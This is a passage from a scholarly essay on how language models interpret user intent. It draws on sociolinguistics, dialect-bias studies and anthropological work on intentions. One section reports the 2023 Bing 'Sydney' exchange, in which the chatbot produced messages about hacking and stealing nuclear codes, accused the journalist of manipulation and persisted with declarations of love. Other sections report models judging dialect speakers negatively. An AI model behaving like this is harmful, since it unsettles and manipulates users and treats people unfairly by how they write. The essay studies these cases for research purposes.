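A reader can also learn things from a message that its writer never meant to convey. Suppose the user in the draft example types "can u clean this up b4 i send it to her tmrw". The request is the same, but a reader may now guess that the user is young, in a hurry or on a phone. The user probably didn't intend any of these guesses, and some may be wrong.

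According to the recoverability argument, text gives a model too little evidence of what the user means. Text is also evidence of many other things, which creates a different difficulty. A model that learns to predict text learns to use any evidence that helps, as Andreas's small network did when it inferred what kind of author had written an article.

### Signs that point

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce classified signs by how they relate to what they stand for. An *icon* resembles what it stands for, as a portrait does. A *symbol* stands for something by convention, as the word "dog" does. An *index* points to something because the two occur together or have some other real connection. Smoke is an index of fire, and a pointing finger is an index of whatever it points at. An index doesn't require an intention. The spots that mean measles in Grice's example are an index,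 and so is the "b4" typed by someone using one thumb.

Kaplan's indexicals, such as "I" and "tomorrow", are indexes that also refer to something. The anthropologist Michael Silverstein thought scholars of language had concentrated on reference and neglected the other things that words point to. *Toward a Linguistic Anthropological Account of Deixis in Interaction* (Williams, 2009) sets out the two distinctions Silverstein drew in 1976.

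The first distinction is between *referential* and *non-referential* indexes. A referential index contributes to what a sentence is about, so a user who changes "tomorrow" to "today" describes a different plan. A non-referential index affects only what a reader might conclude about the user or the occasion, as when a user changes "before" to "b4" and the plan stays the same.

The second is between indexes that *presuppose* some feature of the situation and indexes that help *create* it. "This" presupposes something that both parties can identify, and it fails if the user forgot to paste in the draft. A friendly greeting can help to create a friendship. The two distinctions combine to give four types:

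| | Presupposes a situation | Helps create a situation |
|---|---|---|
| Refers | "this", after the user has pasted in a draft | "you", when it singles out one person in a group |
| Only points | "Hiya" to an old friend | "Hiya" to a landlady the user has never met |

As the greeting shows, the same word can be of either type, and Williams cites later anthropologists who think that even "this" helps create the situation it seems to presuppose. The creative uses matter for editing because an assistant that changes "Hiya" to "Dear Ms Okafor" changes the user's relationship with the landlady, even though the request for repairs stays the same.

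### How a vowel became a souvenir

Silverstein also argued that these signs acquire social meaning in layers, which he called *orders of indexicality*. */aw/ Goes Dahntahn* (Johnstone, 2007) gives a clear example from Pittsburgh, where some people pronounce "downtown" as "dahntahn".

At the first order, the pronunciation only correlates with a kind of speaker. A visiting linguist could find that it is rare outside southwestern Pennsylvania and most common among working-class men born in Pittsburgh. Speakers in the close-knit immigrant neighbourhoods of the early twentieth century didn't notice it, because everyone they knew talked the same way.

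At the second order, people notice the correlation and use it. As Pittsburghers began to move around and mix, some came to hear "dahntahn" as working-class or incorrect. Those who could pronounce the word either way might avoid the local vowel to sound educated, or use it more to sound like their neighbours.

At the third order, people talk about the accent itself and perform it. The name "Pittsburghese" seems to date from 1967. Shops later sold mugs, T-shirts and a talking doll with examples of it, and people who didn't normally speak that way could put on the accent to show they knew how Pittsburghers sound.

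The older layers survive alongside the newer ones. Johnstone interviewed Esther R., who was born in 1917 and used the local vowel every time it could occur. She couldn't hear the difference between the two pronunciations of "I bought a house", and she didn't think people in Pittsburgh had an accent. Jason E., born in 1987, said he didn't speak Pittsburghese and found it ugly, but he happily performed it. He got the vowel slightly wrong until Johnstone pronounced it for him.

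Esther R. can't have meant anything, in Grice's sense, by her vowel, because she didn't know there was an alternative, but Jason E. did mean something when he put the accent on. A listener who heard only the word "dahntahn" might not know which kind of speaker said it.

An assistant that receives only typed messages won't hear vowels, but the same thing happens with written words. In *The History of Yinz and the Outlook for Pittsburghese*, Johnstone (2013) describes how people came to associate "yinz", a Pittsburgh word for "you" in the plural, with bad grammar, then with class and place. Some now associate it with being young and fashionable. During a summit in the city, a protester carried a sign that read "Yinz' live in a police state". Johnstone points out that Pittsburghers never spell the word with an apostrophe, so the spelling suggests that the sign writer was an outsider trying to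 sound local.

Suppose the draft contains "yinz". The word may be a joke or a sign of affection in a letter to an old friend from Pittsburgh, but it may be a slip in a job application. An assistant that removes it as an error could be doing what the user wants, or it could be removing humor or affection that the user intended.

### Stance before identity

Elinor Ochs argued that a way of writing is usually connected to a kind of person through an intermediate step. Readers often skip that step. Her example, as Williams reports it, is a set of Japanese sentence-ending particles that people associate with women. The particles directly index an emotional stance. People associate that stance with a female way of speaking, so the particles index gender only indirectly.

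English has similar cases, such as the tentative "Sorry to bother you, I was just wondering whether it might be possible". Some readers will associate this wording with women, junior staff or people writing in a second language, but a confident man asking for a large favour may write the same thing. Inferring a tentative stance from the wording is fairly safe, and much less risky than inferring the writer's identity. An assistant usually needs to infer only the stance to choose a suitable tone for its reply.

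The linguist John Gumperz studied how people use such features to show how others should take what they say. He called them *contextualisation cues*, and they include word choice, grammar, pitch, tempo and laughter. Levinson considers the notion central to Gumperz's programme in *Contextualizing 'Contextualization Cues'* (1997). For example, the way someone says "I love that idea" shows whether they love it or are being sarcastic (Center for Intercultural Dialogue, *Contextualization Cues*, 2021).

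Gumperz's best-known case concerns a British cafeteria where the staff and customers had come to dislike each other. According to KPBS (2014), the British women who worked there said "Gravy?" with a rising tone, and customers heard an offer. Newer staff from India and Pakistan said "Gravy" with a falling tone, and customers heard something like "This is gravy, take it or leave it." Gumperz recorded the conversations and noticed the difference. He then discussed the results with both groups, focusing on how each interpreted the other rather than on teaching proper English.

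The falling tone differs slightly from Esther R.'s vowel because the newer staff presumably used it as part of an ordinary offer, even if they couldn't have described it. They meant the offer but not the rudeness that customers heard in it. This makes it hard to divide a message neatly into what its writer meant and what they revealed unintentionally. For example, a user who ends a one-word message with a full stop may be annoyed, or may just be punctuating the way they were taught.

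### When a cue serves the request and when it replaces it

Acting on unintended cues can be helpful. Suppose a user wants help with a draft letter that opens "Dear Ms Okafor" and continues "I should be grateful if you would", but types the request in lower case with many abbreviations. A sensible assistant keeps the letter formal and answers the user in a relaxed way. The user didn't ask for either, and may not have thought about formality at all, but would be annoyed to get back a letter that began "hey".

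Now suppose the user writes "Just fix the typos", and the grammar of their letter to the landlady suggests that English is their second language. The assistant infers that the user lacks confidence in English and rewrites every sentence in idiomatic prose. The inference may be correct, but the assistant has overridden the request. The user may want the landlady to recognise their voice, or may need to understand every word of a letter that could end up in a dispute.

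Being accurate about the user therefore isn't enough. The cue in the first case helped settle something the request left open, but in the second the assistant used a cue to replace something the request had settled.

"Clean this up" is vague enough that a small cue could reasonably change how an assistant interprets it. If an assistant has found that people who type in a hurry mostly want light corrections, then seeing "b4" for "before" should make it think the user is more likely to want them, even though the user didn't mean to convey their hurry.

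### What a chatbot made of a journalist's friendliness

Cues can also build up over a conversation. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) examines a well-known long exchange from 2023 between the journalist Kevin Roose and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, code-named Sydney internally. Roose pressed it to reveal secret desires, and it produced messages about hacking, spreading misinformation and stealing nuclear codes, followed by messages accusing him of manipulating it and asking him to leave it alone. After he apologised, it wrote that it loved him, and he couldn't get it to change the subject.

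Jones and colleagues describe the exchange without attributing feelings to either side, focusing on politeness and repetition. In English conversation, people who are asked a question are expected to answer it or to soften their refusal. Sydney apologised when Roose asked for the code name and explained that it was confidential, but Roose repeatedly ignored Sydney's questions about him.

Sydney's repetitions were stiff at first. When asked if it had a lot of anxiety, it replied, "I don't have a lot of anxiety." Later, it used Roose's own phrases to argue with him. When he asked it "as a friend" to keep going, it said it was telling him, as a friend, that it didn't want to. When he called its declarations "love-bombing", it said it wanted to "love-learn" him. Jones and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned a good deal about how arguments and lovers' talk work in American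 English.

Jones and colleagues dispute Roose's claim that the declaration of love came "out of nowhere". Roose had typed in casual lower case, asked about feelings and secrets, and repeatedly professed friendship, as people do in intimate conversations. Sydney introduced the declaration with "Can I tell you a secret?", much as a person might. In Silverstein's terms, Roose's wording had helped to create a relationship, and the chatbot responded to that relationship, although Roose presumably wanted a good story.

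This reading of the transcript is plausible, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it remains conjecture unless someone can inspect the model. They also report that other commentators explain it differently, saying Roose's questions steered the model towards the many stories people have written about sinister machines. Both explanations could be true. The chatbot is also very old now, and one conversation can't show how often this happens.

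Jones and colleagues propose a field they call *cultural interpretability*, which would study how models represent the relations between language and culture. They organise it around three themes:

- *Relativity* concerns differences between languages and cultures. Some languages require speakers to mark how they know what they are reporting. Speakers of Kaluli, in Papua New Guinea, prefer talk that overlaps, which a chat window with one speaker per turn doesn't allow.
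- *Variation* concerns the different ways people use one language, such as dialects and the styles that suit particular settings. Developers have to decide whether one variety should be the default for everybody.
- *Indexicality* concerns what those choices suggest about people and their relationships. Developers have to decide how far a chatbot should respond to such suggestions in a user's wording, and what its own wording should suggest.

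Jones and colleagues want designers to test more than accuracy and fluency. They complain that tests often compare a model's output with a single set of Anglo-centric answers, and so can't determine whether Sydney's politeness was appropriate, or for whom. They also want designers to consider when a model should write in a minority's variety of a language, since this may make a product more inclusive or may reinforce a stereotype, and to keep studying how people use models after release. They warn that conversational skill isn't good in itself, because politeness can also be used to manipulate people. They don't say how responsive a chatbot should be to a user's wording, which is what developers would most like to know.

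### The same message in another dialect

Dialect is a convenient cue to study because researchers can write one message in two dialects and compare a model's responses. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used this approach to find what they called covert racism. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises their results: models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only features of African American English implied the writer's race. A developer who tested only for explicit prejudice could easily have missed the bias.

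Hofmann also took part in a study of German dialects, which more than 40% of people in Germany speak. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired sentences from seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, with standard German versions. Models associated adjectives with the writers in one task and made decisions about them in another. Every model associated dialect speakers with more negative traits and showed the same bias in its decisions.

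One result was the opposite of what the American research found. Telling a German-language model outright that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in the dialect. Perhaps developers have trained models not to disparage racial groups by name but have given less thought to speakers of regional dialects, such as Bavarians. If so, the models learned to be careful about particular groups without learning a general rule against judging people by how they talk.

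In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The tweets in each pair expressed the same intent, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. Earlier tests had shown models one dialect at a time, but the bias was greater when models compared the two directly. This result is therefore more worrying for tasks that compare people, such as ranking job applicants, than for tasks such as editing a letter, where an assistant usually sees only one user's messages.

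All three studies had models judge the writer, which users rarely ask an assistant to do. For intent alignment, it matters more whether dialect changes how a model handles the request. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which models distorted the sentiment of messages in African American English and failed to give suitable replies. It also cites research in which grammar and word choice typical of the dialect changed whether a system classified a text as hateful or harmful. An assistant with this fault might mistake an affectionate letter for a hostile one and try to soften it. That would be unfair to the user and a failure to understand what they wrote.

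Part of the cause is a shortage of examples. African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections of training text, according to *Dialect vs Demographics*. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that every language model is a model of the particular variety of language its training text represents, whether or not its developers know which variety that is. They expect a model to work less well for people who write differently, and recommend choosing training text that accurately represents the intended varieties.

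Better text probably won't be enough. In one study that *Dialect vs Demographics* describes, reward models were on average 4% less accurate with texts in African American English. Training meant to fit a model to what users want may therefore push it away from how some of them write. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) examined each stage of building a model and found that every one introduces some disadvantage. Fixing one stage reduced the disparity measured there but didn't close the underlying gap.

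### Whether to filter out what the user did not mean

One response is that a model aligned to a user's intent should ignore everything the user didn't mean to convey. Kunievsky and Evans's first condition amounts to this, since it requires the same response to any two prompts with the same intent. Developers can try to train models to meet it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* examines one such method, counterfactual fairness finetuning, which is based on the idea that a model should treat a message as it would if the writer belonged to another group.

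A good argument for this position is that people can't control signals they don't know they are giving. Esther R. couldn't have corrected a false impression created by a vowel she didn't hear. A user whose grammar leads an assistant to give simpler explanations may never find out that other people get fuller ones.

Any reading of a message relies on some cues the user didn't intend, so someone has to choose which to use. Johnstone mentions that Pittsburghers say "redd up" for "tidy". If a user writes "Can you redd this up before I send it to her?", the assistant has to recognise the dialect to understand the request. A model that discarded dialect before interpreting the message would lose part of what the user meant to say.

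A reply that ignores the user's dialect isn't neutral either, because standard English is one variety among others and has its own associations. For example, a letter to a sister in standard English can seem cold. Some people also use a dialect to show that they belong to a group, so filtering it out removes something they wanted a reader to notice. Silverstein adds in *The dialectics of indexical semiosis* that these signs work only through assumptions about what they show, and that such assumptions (part of what anthropologists call a semiotic ideology) belong to particular groups. A model deciding whether "yinz" sounds ignorant, friendly or fashionable must therefore rely on some group's assumptions.

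These objections defeat strict filtering, but they don't justify using every cue for every purpose. An assistant can use dialect to work out what a user is asking without using it to estimate how clever they are. Two users who ask the same question about their tax should get the same figure. The first side is right about such cases, and the second side has no reason to disagree.

The boundary is harder to draw when the right answer depends on who is asking. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) includes medical prompts, which someone had to review to label which responses *should* vary with the user's identity. For example, a question about a drug may need a different answer if the user is pregnant. But a model that guesses this from the user's style and adjusts its answer without saying so takes a risk that a doctor would avoid by asking.

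Developers now make most of these choices, through the text they select and the people they hire to rank responses. Users can make some of them if an assistant shows what it has assumed. In the draft example, it could write, "I've corrected the spelling but kept 'yinz'. Would you like standard English instead?" This works for choices the user can see in the letter, but it doesn't help a job applicant whose dialect lowered a model's rating, because the applicant isn't the user and never sees the rating.

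## Anthropological accounts of intention

Grice's theory and the developers' guidelines both assume that a speaker has something in mind and that understanding the speaker means finding out what it is. In the 1980s, several anthropologists began to object that this assumption reflects how some Western societies think about talk, and that people elsewhere interpret one another without it. If they are right, premise 2 of the recoverability argument, that the user has a definite intention before the model replies, may be a belief held in some societies rather than a fact about people in general.

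The anthropologists' evidence could support any of three claims about a society:

- People there avoid talking about what others intend.
- They hold speakers to the consequences of their words, whatever the speakers meant.
- Speakers there have no definite intentions behind their words.

Only the last claim contradicts premise 2, and it is much the hardest to establish.

### Commands and promises

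Michelle Rosaldo lived among the Ilongots, who hunted and gardened in the forests of northern Luzon in the Philippines. In *The things we do with words* (1982), she reports that Ilongots think of language first as action and treat the command, such as an adult telling a child to fetch water, as the exemplary act of speech. They care less about what the speaker privately means than about the social setting in which others hear the words.

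Rosaldo used this to criticise John Searle's theory of speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as promising, ordering and apologising. Searle sorted speech acts into five kinds, partly by the state of mind each expresses. For example, a promise expresses an intention to act, and a request expresses a wish that the hearer act. He meant the five kinds to apply to every language, but Rosaldo thought they reflected English speakers' ideas about people, and that Searle's favourite example, the promise, had made this hard to see. With a promise, we ask whether the speaker is sincere, so meaning seems to begin inside a person and then come out, whereas with an order to fetch water, we ask who may tell whom what to do.

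Most prompts are more like Ilongot commands than promises, since nobody wonders whether "clean this up" is sincere. But the hearer still needs to know what the speaker wants done. A child sent for water has to work out how much to bring and how soon, and will be scolded for bringing firewood instead. People have little reason to discuss communicative intentions when they give commands, but that doesn't show that commands work without them.

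Searle could also reply that a theory of what speakers do needn't match what they think they are doing, just as people follow rules of grammar they couldn't state. That is a fair reply, but philosophers often support their theories of meaning by appealing to what "we" would say about an example, and Rosaldo's fieldwork is a reason to ask which speakers that "we" includes.

### An announcement that did not come true

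The best-known case comes from a village in what was then Western Samoa. Duranti (1986), in *Famous Theories and Local Theories*, describes an orator who got in trouble after announcing that someone else would do something, which then didn't happen. According to the contents list of Duranti's *The Anthropology of Intentions*, the orator's name was Loa and the case dates from 7 April 1979.

An English speaker in Loa's position would probably have said he had made the announcement in good faith, but neither Loa nor anyone else mentioned good faith or intentions. People judged his words by their effects, which included a loss of face for the village council, and by his relationship with the person whose message he had delivered. Duranti adds that Samoan speakers generally don't take back the meaning of their words by saying "I didn't mean it". They have to deal with the situation their words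 have created, as other people interpret it.

Duranti connects this with how Samoans think about getting things done. In their view, anyone who drives a car, builds a boat or delivers a baby needs supporters, who define the result as an accomplishment by congratulating the person and are congratulated in return. A performer who wins a prize has to share it with their supporters. Duranti holds that speaker and audience accomplish meaning jointly in the same way, whereas on Grice's account the audience only has to recognise a meaning that is already there. The Samoan word *uiga* means both "meaning" and "action".

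Duranti (1988), in *Intentions, language, and social action in a Samoan context*, used talk from such political and judicial meetings to question whether the "personalist" view of meaning, which centres on the speaker's intention, holds everywhere. There is strong evidence that the council held Loa responsible for what his words did, but much weaker evidence about what he had in mind. The case is striking only because we suppose that he believed his own announcement.

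Societies that often talk about intentions still ignore them on some occasions. English law can convict a butcher of selling bad meat even if the butcher reasonably believed it was good, but this doesn't mean that English butchers have no intentions. A formal council where the village's reputation is at stake may be another such occasion.

Duranti later described this avoidance more precisely in *The avoidance of intentional discourse* (2014), a chapter of the book. Samoans have the words to speculate about someone's feelings and motives, but they prefer not to. When someone at a meeting raises the cause of a person's bad behaviour, the others soon dismiss or ignore the subject. Holders of chiefly titles condemn lying as a violation of trust, but they seldom discuss what the liar hoped to achieve. If they explain the lie at all, they give a stock reason, such as drink, even when there is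 no sign that the person had been drinking.

The detail about lying is useful because calling a false statement a lie normally distinguishes it from an honest mistake, based on what the speaker believed and was trying to do. The title holders therefore seem to take some notice of intentions, even though they don't care to discuss them.

The 1986 paper also draws on grammar. Samoans say "the hand was cut" where an English speaker would say "I've cut myself", and "the nose is heavy" for "I have a cold". Duranti thinks such expressions fit a view of people that puts relationships before an inner self. This evidence is suggestive at most, since English speakers also say "my nose is blocked" and still think of the cold as their own.

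Both ways of treating words apply to people who use assistants. Suppose the assistant adds a sentence to the letter in the draft example, promising the landlady her rent by Friday, and the user sends the letter without reading it. If the user then tells the assistant, "I didn't mean you to promise anything," that settles what the user wanted. But the landlady has a written promise, and she may not accept this defence any more than the village council would have.

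### When a child is hard to understand

An adult who can't understand a small child can guess at the meaning ("You want the red cup?") or just ask "What?" and leave the child to try again. Linguists call the second response a *minimal grasp* strategy.

In *Talking to children in Western Samoa*, Ochs compared how caregivers in rural Samoa and in Anglo middle-class families talk with young children, and related their ways of clarifying unclear speech to their beliefs about children. According to Duranti's summary of the findings, Samoan caregivers don't try to read intentions into an infant's early sounds, as the middle-class caregivers do. Samoan adults also prefer not to guess openly at what another adult meant. In *Syncretic Practice*, Reynolds later traced the minimal grasp strategy among Samoan families in Los Angeles, where Samoan and American ideas about raising children coexist.

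An adult who says "What?" to a child who can talk still assumes that the child was trying to say something, since otherwise there would be no point in asking the child to repeat it. The two strategies differ mainly in who has to make the utterance clear. With infants, adults also differ in whether they assume an intention at all. A parent who hears "ba" as a request for the ball may be crediting the baby with an intention it hasn't formed. The Samoan caregivers who don't interpret the sound avoid that mistake, but they may overlook a baby who did want the ball.

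Developers have favoured guessing what users mean. OpenAI, for example, told InstructGPT's labellers to favour answers to the question a user had meant to ask. Someone brought up to find such guesses presumptuous might have preferred simply to be asked to say it again. In the draft example, that person might rather see "What would you like me to change?" than "You'd like me to make this sound less angry, wouldn't you?"

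### Answers that nobody means

In 1987, the linguist John Du Bois made a more radical argument from divination, the practice of using oracles to answer questions. The Azande of central Africa gave poison to a chicken, asked the poison a question, and took the answer from whether the chicken died. In a Yoruba method from West Africa, the diviner throws sixteen cowrie shells, and the number that land with the opening facing up determines which verses the diviner recites. The client then picks the verse that fits their problem. *Finding Meaning in the Text* (Zeitlyn, 2001) describes similar systems, in which the procedure selects passages from texts that are usually learned and obscure.

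Du Bois argued that divination procedures such as casting shells are designed to keep human intention out of the answer. If the diviner could choose the answer, the loser in a dispute could accuse the diviner of taking sides, but when the answer depends on how the shells fall, there is no one to accuse. The answer therefore has meaning even though no person intended it, and much of its authority comes from that.

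Du Bois's examples are good evidence that people can find a meaning in words, and act on it, without attributing it to a human speaker. Many clients do believe that a god or an ancestor is speaking through the shells, so in their minds the answer has an intending speaker. Somebody also composed the verses, and a chicken's death means "yes" only because people agreed beforehand that it would, but no person meant that particular answer to that particular question.

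An assistant's reply resembles the verses in that no person chose its words for the occasion, yet users find advice in it that fits their case. But premise 2 is about the user, who is in the client's position. The client means something by the question, and a diviner who misheard it would answer the wrong one.

A client's question may change during a divination consultation. Zeitlyn's *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* analyses spider divination among the Mambila of Cameroon and Nigeria, who may ask the oracle only questions with two possible answers. If the answers contradict each other, the diviners take this as a rejection of the question and a call to explore other possibilities, not as a failure of the oracle. A client who arrives wanting to know which of two relatives caused an illness may end up asking about something else.

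### Saying that one cannot know another's mind

As Duranti (2014) explains in *Opacity of other minds*, people in several Pacific societies say, or imply by how they behave, that nobody can tell what someone else is thinking. In 2008, Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey drew on reports from the region to describe this view in general terms. They called it the doctrine of the opacity of other minds and argued that it affects how people deal with one another.

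In a passage that Duranti quotes, they allow that the ability to infer what others think may be found in all human beings and play a part in communication everywhere. But they argue that *language ideologies*, people's beliefs about what language is and how it works, may give the ability more or less prominence. Some ideologies may not even allow people to show in speech that they are using it.

Rupert Stasch, writing in the same 2008 collection, went further and treated opacity as political. He worked with the Korowai of West Papua, who often remark that they don't know what other people are thinking. Stasch argued that they are concerned less with what anyone can know than with who has the authority to speak about it. Someone who announces what another person thinks is claiming a kind of power over that person, and the Korowai value their independence highly. English speakers feel something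 similar when they say, "Don't tell me what I want," and they may say it most angrily when the other person has guessed right.

Some people locate this independence in the listener. Slotta, in *The perlocutionary is political*, reports that speakers of Yopno, in Papua New Guinea, stress the listener's active part in the effects of someone's words. Philosophers call these effects *perlocutionary*. Persuading someone is an example, because a speaker can't do it unless the hearer is persuaded. A society can give listeners this role and still suppose that the speaker had an aim.

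If Stasch is right, the opacity doctrine is a reason for an assistant to be careful about what it writes about a user, but not to stop inferring what the user thinks or feels. An assistant that suspects the user is frightened of the landlady can keep the letter firm and polite without telling the user, "I can tell you're nervous about her."

In *Rethinking anti-intentionalism* (2014), the book's opening chapter, Duranti takes a more moderate view than in the 1980s and argues that both sides had overstated their case. Analytic philosophers treated the speaker's intention as central to meaning everywhere, while anthropologists wrote as if some societies did without it. Duranti now finds that the importance of intention varies. Speakers sometimes discuss only consequences and never mention intentions, but people also speculate about intentions in societies that supposedly avoid reading other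 minds. So even the claim that people don't talk about intentions holds only for certain places and occasions. Duranti still differs from the philosophers in treating intentions as dispositions that take shape among other people.

### Tests of belief and blame

Hearers who decline to mention a speaker's intention may still have inferred it. Ethnographers can't easily tell, because someone who politely says nothing looks much the same as someone who has no idea. Psychologists have tried to test whether hearers infer intentions, starting with whether children in societies where people avoid mentioning them learn that people can have false beliefs.

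In *Synchrony in the Onset of Mental-State Reasoning*, Callaghan and colleagues (2005) played the same game with young children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand. One experimenter hid a trinket under one of three bowls and left the room. A second experimenter got the child to move it to another bowl and asked where the first experimenter would look for it when they came back. A child who understands false beliefs should point to the original bowl. Children in all five countries began to do so reliably at about age five.

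Mayer and Träuble (2013) got a very different result in *Synchrony in the Onset of Mental State Understanding Across Cultures?* Most of the Samoan children they tested did not pass until about the age of eight, and around a third of those aged ten to thirteen still failed. If adults rarely discuss what people think, children may take longer to learn how to reason about it. Or they may reason well enough but find it odd that an adult asks them what someone else is thinking. Most of the older children did pass, which would be hard to explain if Samoans had no use for the idea of a private belief. The tests concern beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence about intentions.

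In *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*, Barrett and colleagues (2016) studied blame by telling short stories to more than 300 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. Depending on the version of the story, a person did harm on purpose, for example by stealing a bag, or did the same thing by accident, for example by picking up the wrong bag. Listeners rated how bad the act was.

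People in all ten societies studied took intentions or other mitigating circumstances into account, but to greatly varying degrees. On Yasawa, a Fijian island where people avoid speculating about other minds, the difference between how people judged deliberate and accidental acts was among the smallest. The effect of intention also depended on the act. The Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia judged poisoning a water supply about equally bad whether or not the person had meant to do it.

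This evidence is the best support for the claim that some people hold others responsible for consequences rather than intentions, though it shows that the difference is one of degree. It also makes Loa's case seem less unusual, because the Hadza and the Himba are not known for an opacity doctrine. People who depend on one well may simply think that anyone near it should be careful.

McNamara and colleagues (2019) separated what Yasawans can infer from what they normally attend to. In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, so the outcome mattered more to them than the intention. But after the researchers prompted them to think about people's thoughts, they judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents. A short exercise can't have taught adults what an intention is, so they must have understood intentions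 already and given them less weight.

None of these experiments tested how people interpret requests. A society could ignore intentions when blaming someone for a spoiled well, yet rely on them completely when working out what "clean this up" means. Still, the experiments are strong evidence against the claim that such people have no private intentions, or no idea of them.

### A belief about signs, applied to AI

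The anthropologist Webb Keane calls people's assumptions about what counts as a sign and how signs work *semiotic ideology*. Keane studied Dutch Calvinist missionaries on the Indonesian island of Sumba, who thought a prayer should sincerely express what was in the speaker's heart. Sumbanese ritual speakers used set phrases handed down from the ancestors, and the words were powerful partly because they weren't the speakers' own. A missionary and a ritual speaker who heard the same prayer could therefore disagree about whether it was good.

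The phrase "user intent" also rests on a semiotic ideology, the assumption that a prompt is the outward sign of something that exists inside the user. Duranti uses Silverstein's term for this way of thinking, the "reflectionist point of view", in which language represents a reality that already exists in the world or in the mind. An ideology in this sense can be true, but people tend to take it for granted, which is a reason to test it.

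Linguistic anthropologists published two collections on AI in 2026. *Language machines* (Lamoureaux, Castelle and Weichselbraun, 2026) introduces a special issue of the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology*. It explains how the field came to sideline language technologies, partly because of its own language ideologies, and calls for research on how people use and think about language models. Keane and Constantine Nakassis edited the other collection, for the *Journal of the Royal Anthropological Institute*. *JRAI thematic cluster* (Nakassis, 2026) lists the collection's subjects, which include the authority of chatbots, the use of AI to translate animal communication, and the making of speech technology.

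Neither collection takes user intent as its main subject. Keane's article on authority is closer to Du Bois's question about oracles, which asks why people defer to words that no person stands behind. Gershon's afterword to the Keane and Nakassis collection, *Linguistic anthropology of AI* (2026), comes closest to discussing users. Gershon examines how people use their full range of ways to communicate to accomplish complicated social tasks with others, and argues that a language model's communicative agency is different. Like Birhane and McGann's argument, Gershon's is about what kind of agent a model is, not whether it can interpret a request.

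Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024), in *The problem of alignment*, describe alignment as imposing norms on a statistical model, but they think this description is too simple because the adjustment goes both ways. Developers train models to behave as people expect, while users learn what a model responds to and reword their questions accordingly. If so, a prompt partly reflects what the user thinks the model can handle. A user who has learned that vague requests bring back a rewritten letter might type "fix typos only", even if they would have welcomed a few other changes.

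Hristova and colleagues also report an experiment that closely resembles the draft example. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to act as an editor and gave it fragments of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, a novel full of deliberately broken rules. They wanted to see which passages it would correct as anomalies, since the corrections reveal what prose the model treats as normal. They distinguish what is statistically likely in the training text from what people accept as proper, two kinds of norm that are easy to confuse.

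Joyce's broken rules matter for intent alignment because he broke them deliberately. An editor who corrects them makes the English more ordinary but defeats his purpose. Most users' odd sentences are accidents, so an assistant that corrects them will usually please the user, but it will be wrong when someone has left out all the commas for effect. The assistant has to recover what the writer intended, and this problem arises only because the writer intended something. The experiment therefore fits premise 2 better than the paper's wider argument might suggest.

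Schmer-Galunder (2025), in *Anthropology for AI*, argues that developers have mistaken one culture's picture of people for human nature. In that picture, people are separate individuals who rationally pursue stable preferences. "Human values are not preferences waiting to be extracted," Schmer-Galunder writes, because they emerge from what people do together. A gift, for instance, can create a bond or an obligation that a system built to find efficient outcomes would miss. Schmer-Galunder takes up Alondra Nelson's call for "thick alignment", a term adapted from Clifford Geertz's "thick description". Thick alignment would attend to the cultural setting that gives people's behaviour its meaning, while "thin" alignment looks only at behaviour and stated preferences.

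The paper is about values and who gets to define them, so most of it is not directly relevant to what a user meant by a message. The example of the gift does apply to editing. If the letter to the landlady ends by thanking her for some plums, an assistant shortening the letter might cut that sentence because it has nothing to do with the broken boiler, even though it may be what persuades her to fix it.

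But thick description is an odd tool to use against intentions, because it relies on them. Geertz introduced it with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which two boys rapidly close one eye, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A thin description would be the same for both boys, while a thick description would include that the second is deliberately sending someone a message in a code they share. The code is cultural, but the boy must still intend to wink. The difference between the twitch and the wink is very nearly Grice's distinction between natural and nonnatural meaning.

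### What remains of premise 2

The ethnography supports the claim that people in some societies often avoid talking about others' intentions and, to varying degrees, the claim that they hold speakers responsible for the consequences of what they say. It gives little support to the claim that speakers have no definite intentions. People who condemn liars, ask a child to repeat something, or judge a failed attempt more harshly after thinking about people's thoughts assume that others have something in mind.

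A better argument against private intentions, which Duranti used in 1986, comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Wittgenstein argued that what a person means can't depend only on what is in their head, because any rule for using a word needs other people who agree on what counts as following it. He also denied that an intention is a state of consciousness. Duranti thought Wittgenstein's position closely resembled the Samoan view that words mean what others accept them as meaning in a particular setting.

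Someone can accept all of this and still keep premise 2. For the user in the draft example to have an intention, it is enough that they were already disposed to accept some replies and reject others, and that English speakers share enough practice with "clean up" for the words to convey this. The user needn't have had a sentence or picture in mind that spelled out the request. Such an intention isn't wholly private and doesn't determine the meaning of the words by itself, but the user can have it before the model replies.

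Anthropologists have a stronger case against the authority that intent alignment gives to the user's intention, which premise 2 doesn't mention. When a user writes, "No, I meant the spelling," developers want the assistant to treat this as settling what the request meant. Loa's council would not have accepted such a correction from Loa. Developers have a good reason for their choice, since an assistant is there to help the user and a misplaced comma doesn't damage anyone's standing. But they are still choosing whose account of the words should count, and that choice becomes harder to defend once the letter reaches the landlady.

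Some users may not want this authority, either. The Samoan evidence comes largely from councils and families, where speakers have ranks and reputations to protect. A title holder who would never say "I didn't mean it" in front of the village might say it freely to a program on a phone, or might find it natural to accept the program's misreading and ask for something new. In the second case, a developer who measures misunderstanding by counting users' complaints would wrongly conclude that the assistant had understood.

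## Intentions settled in the course of an exchange

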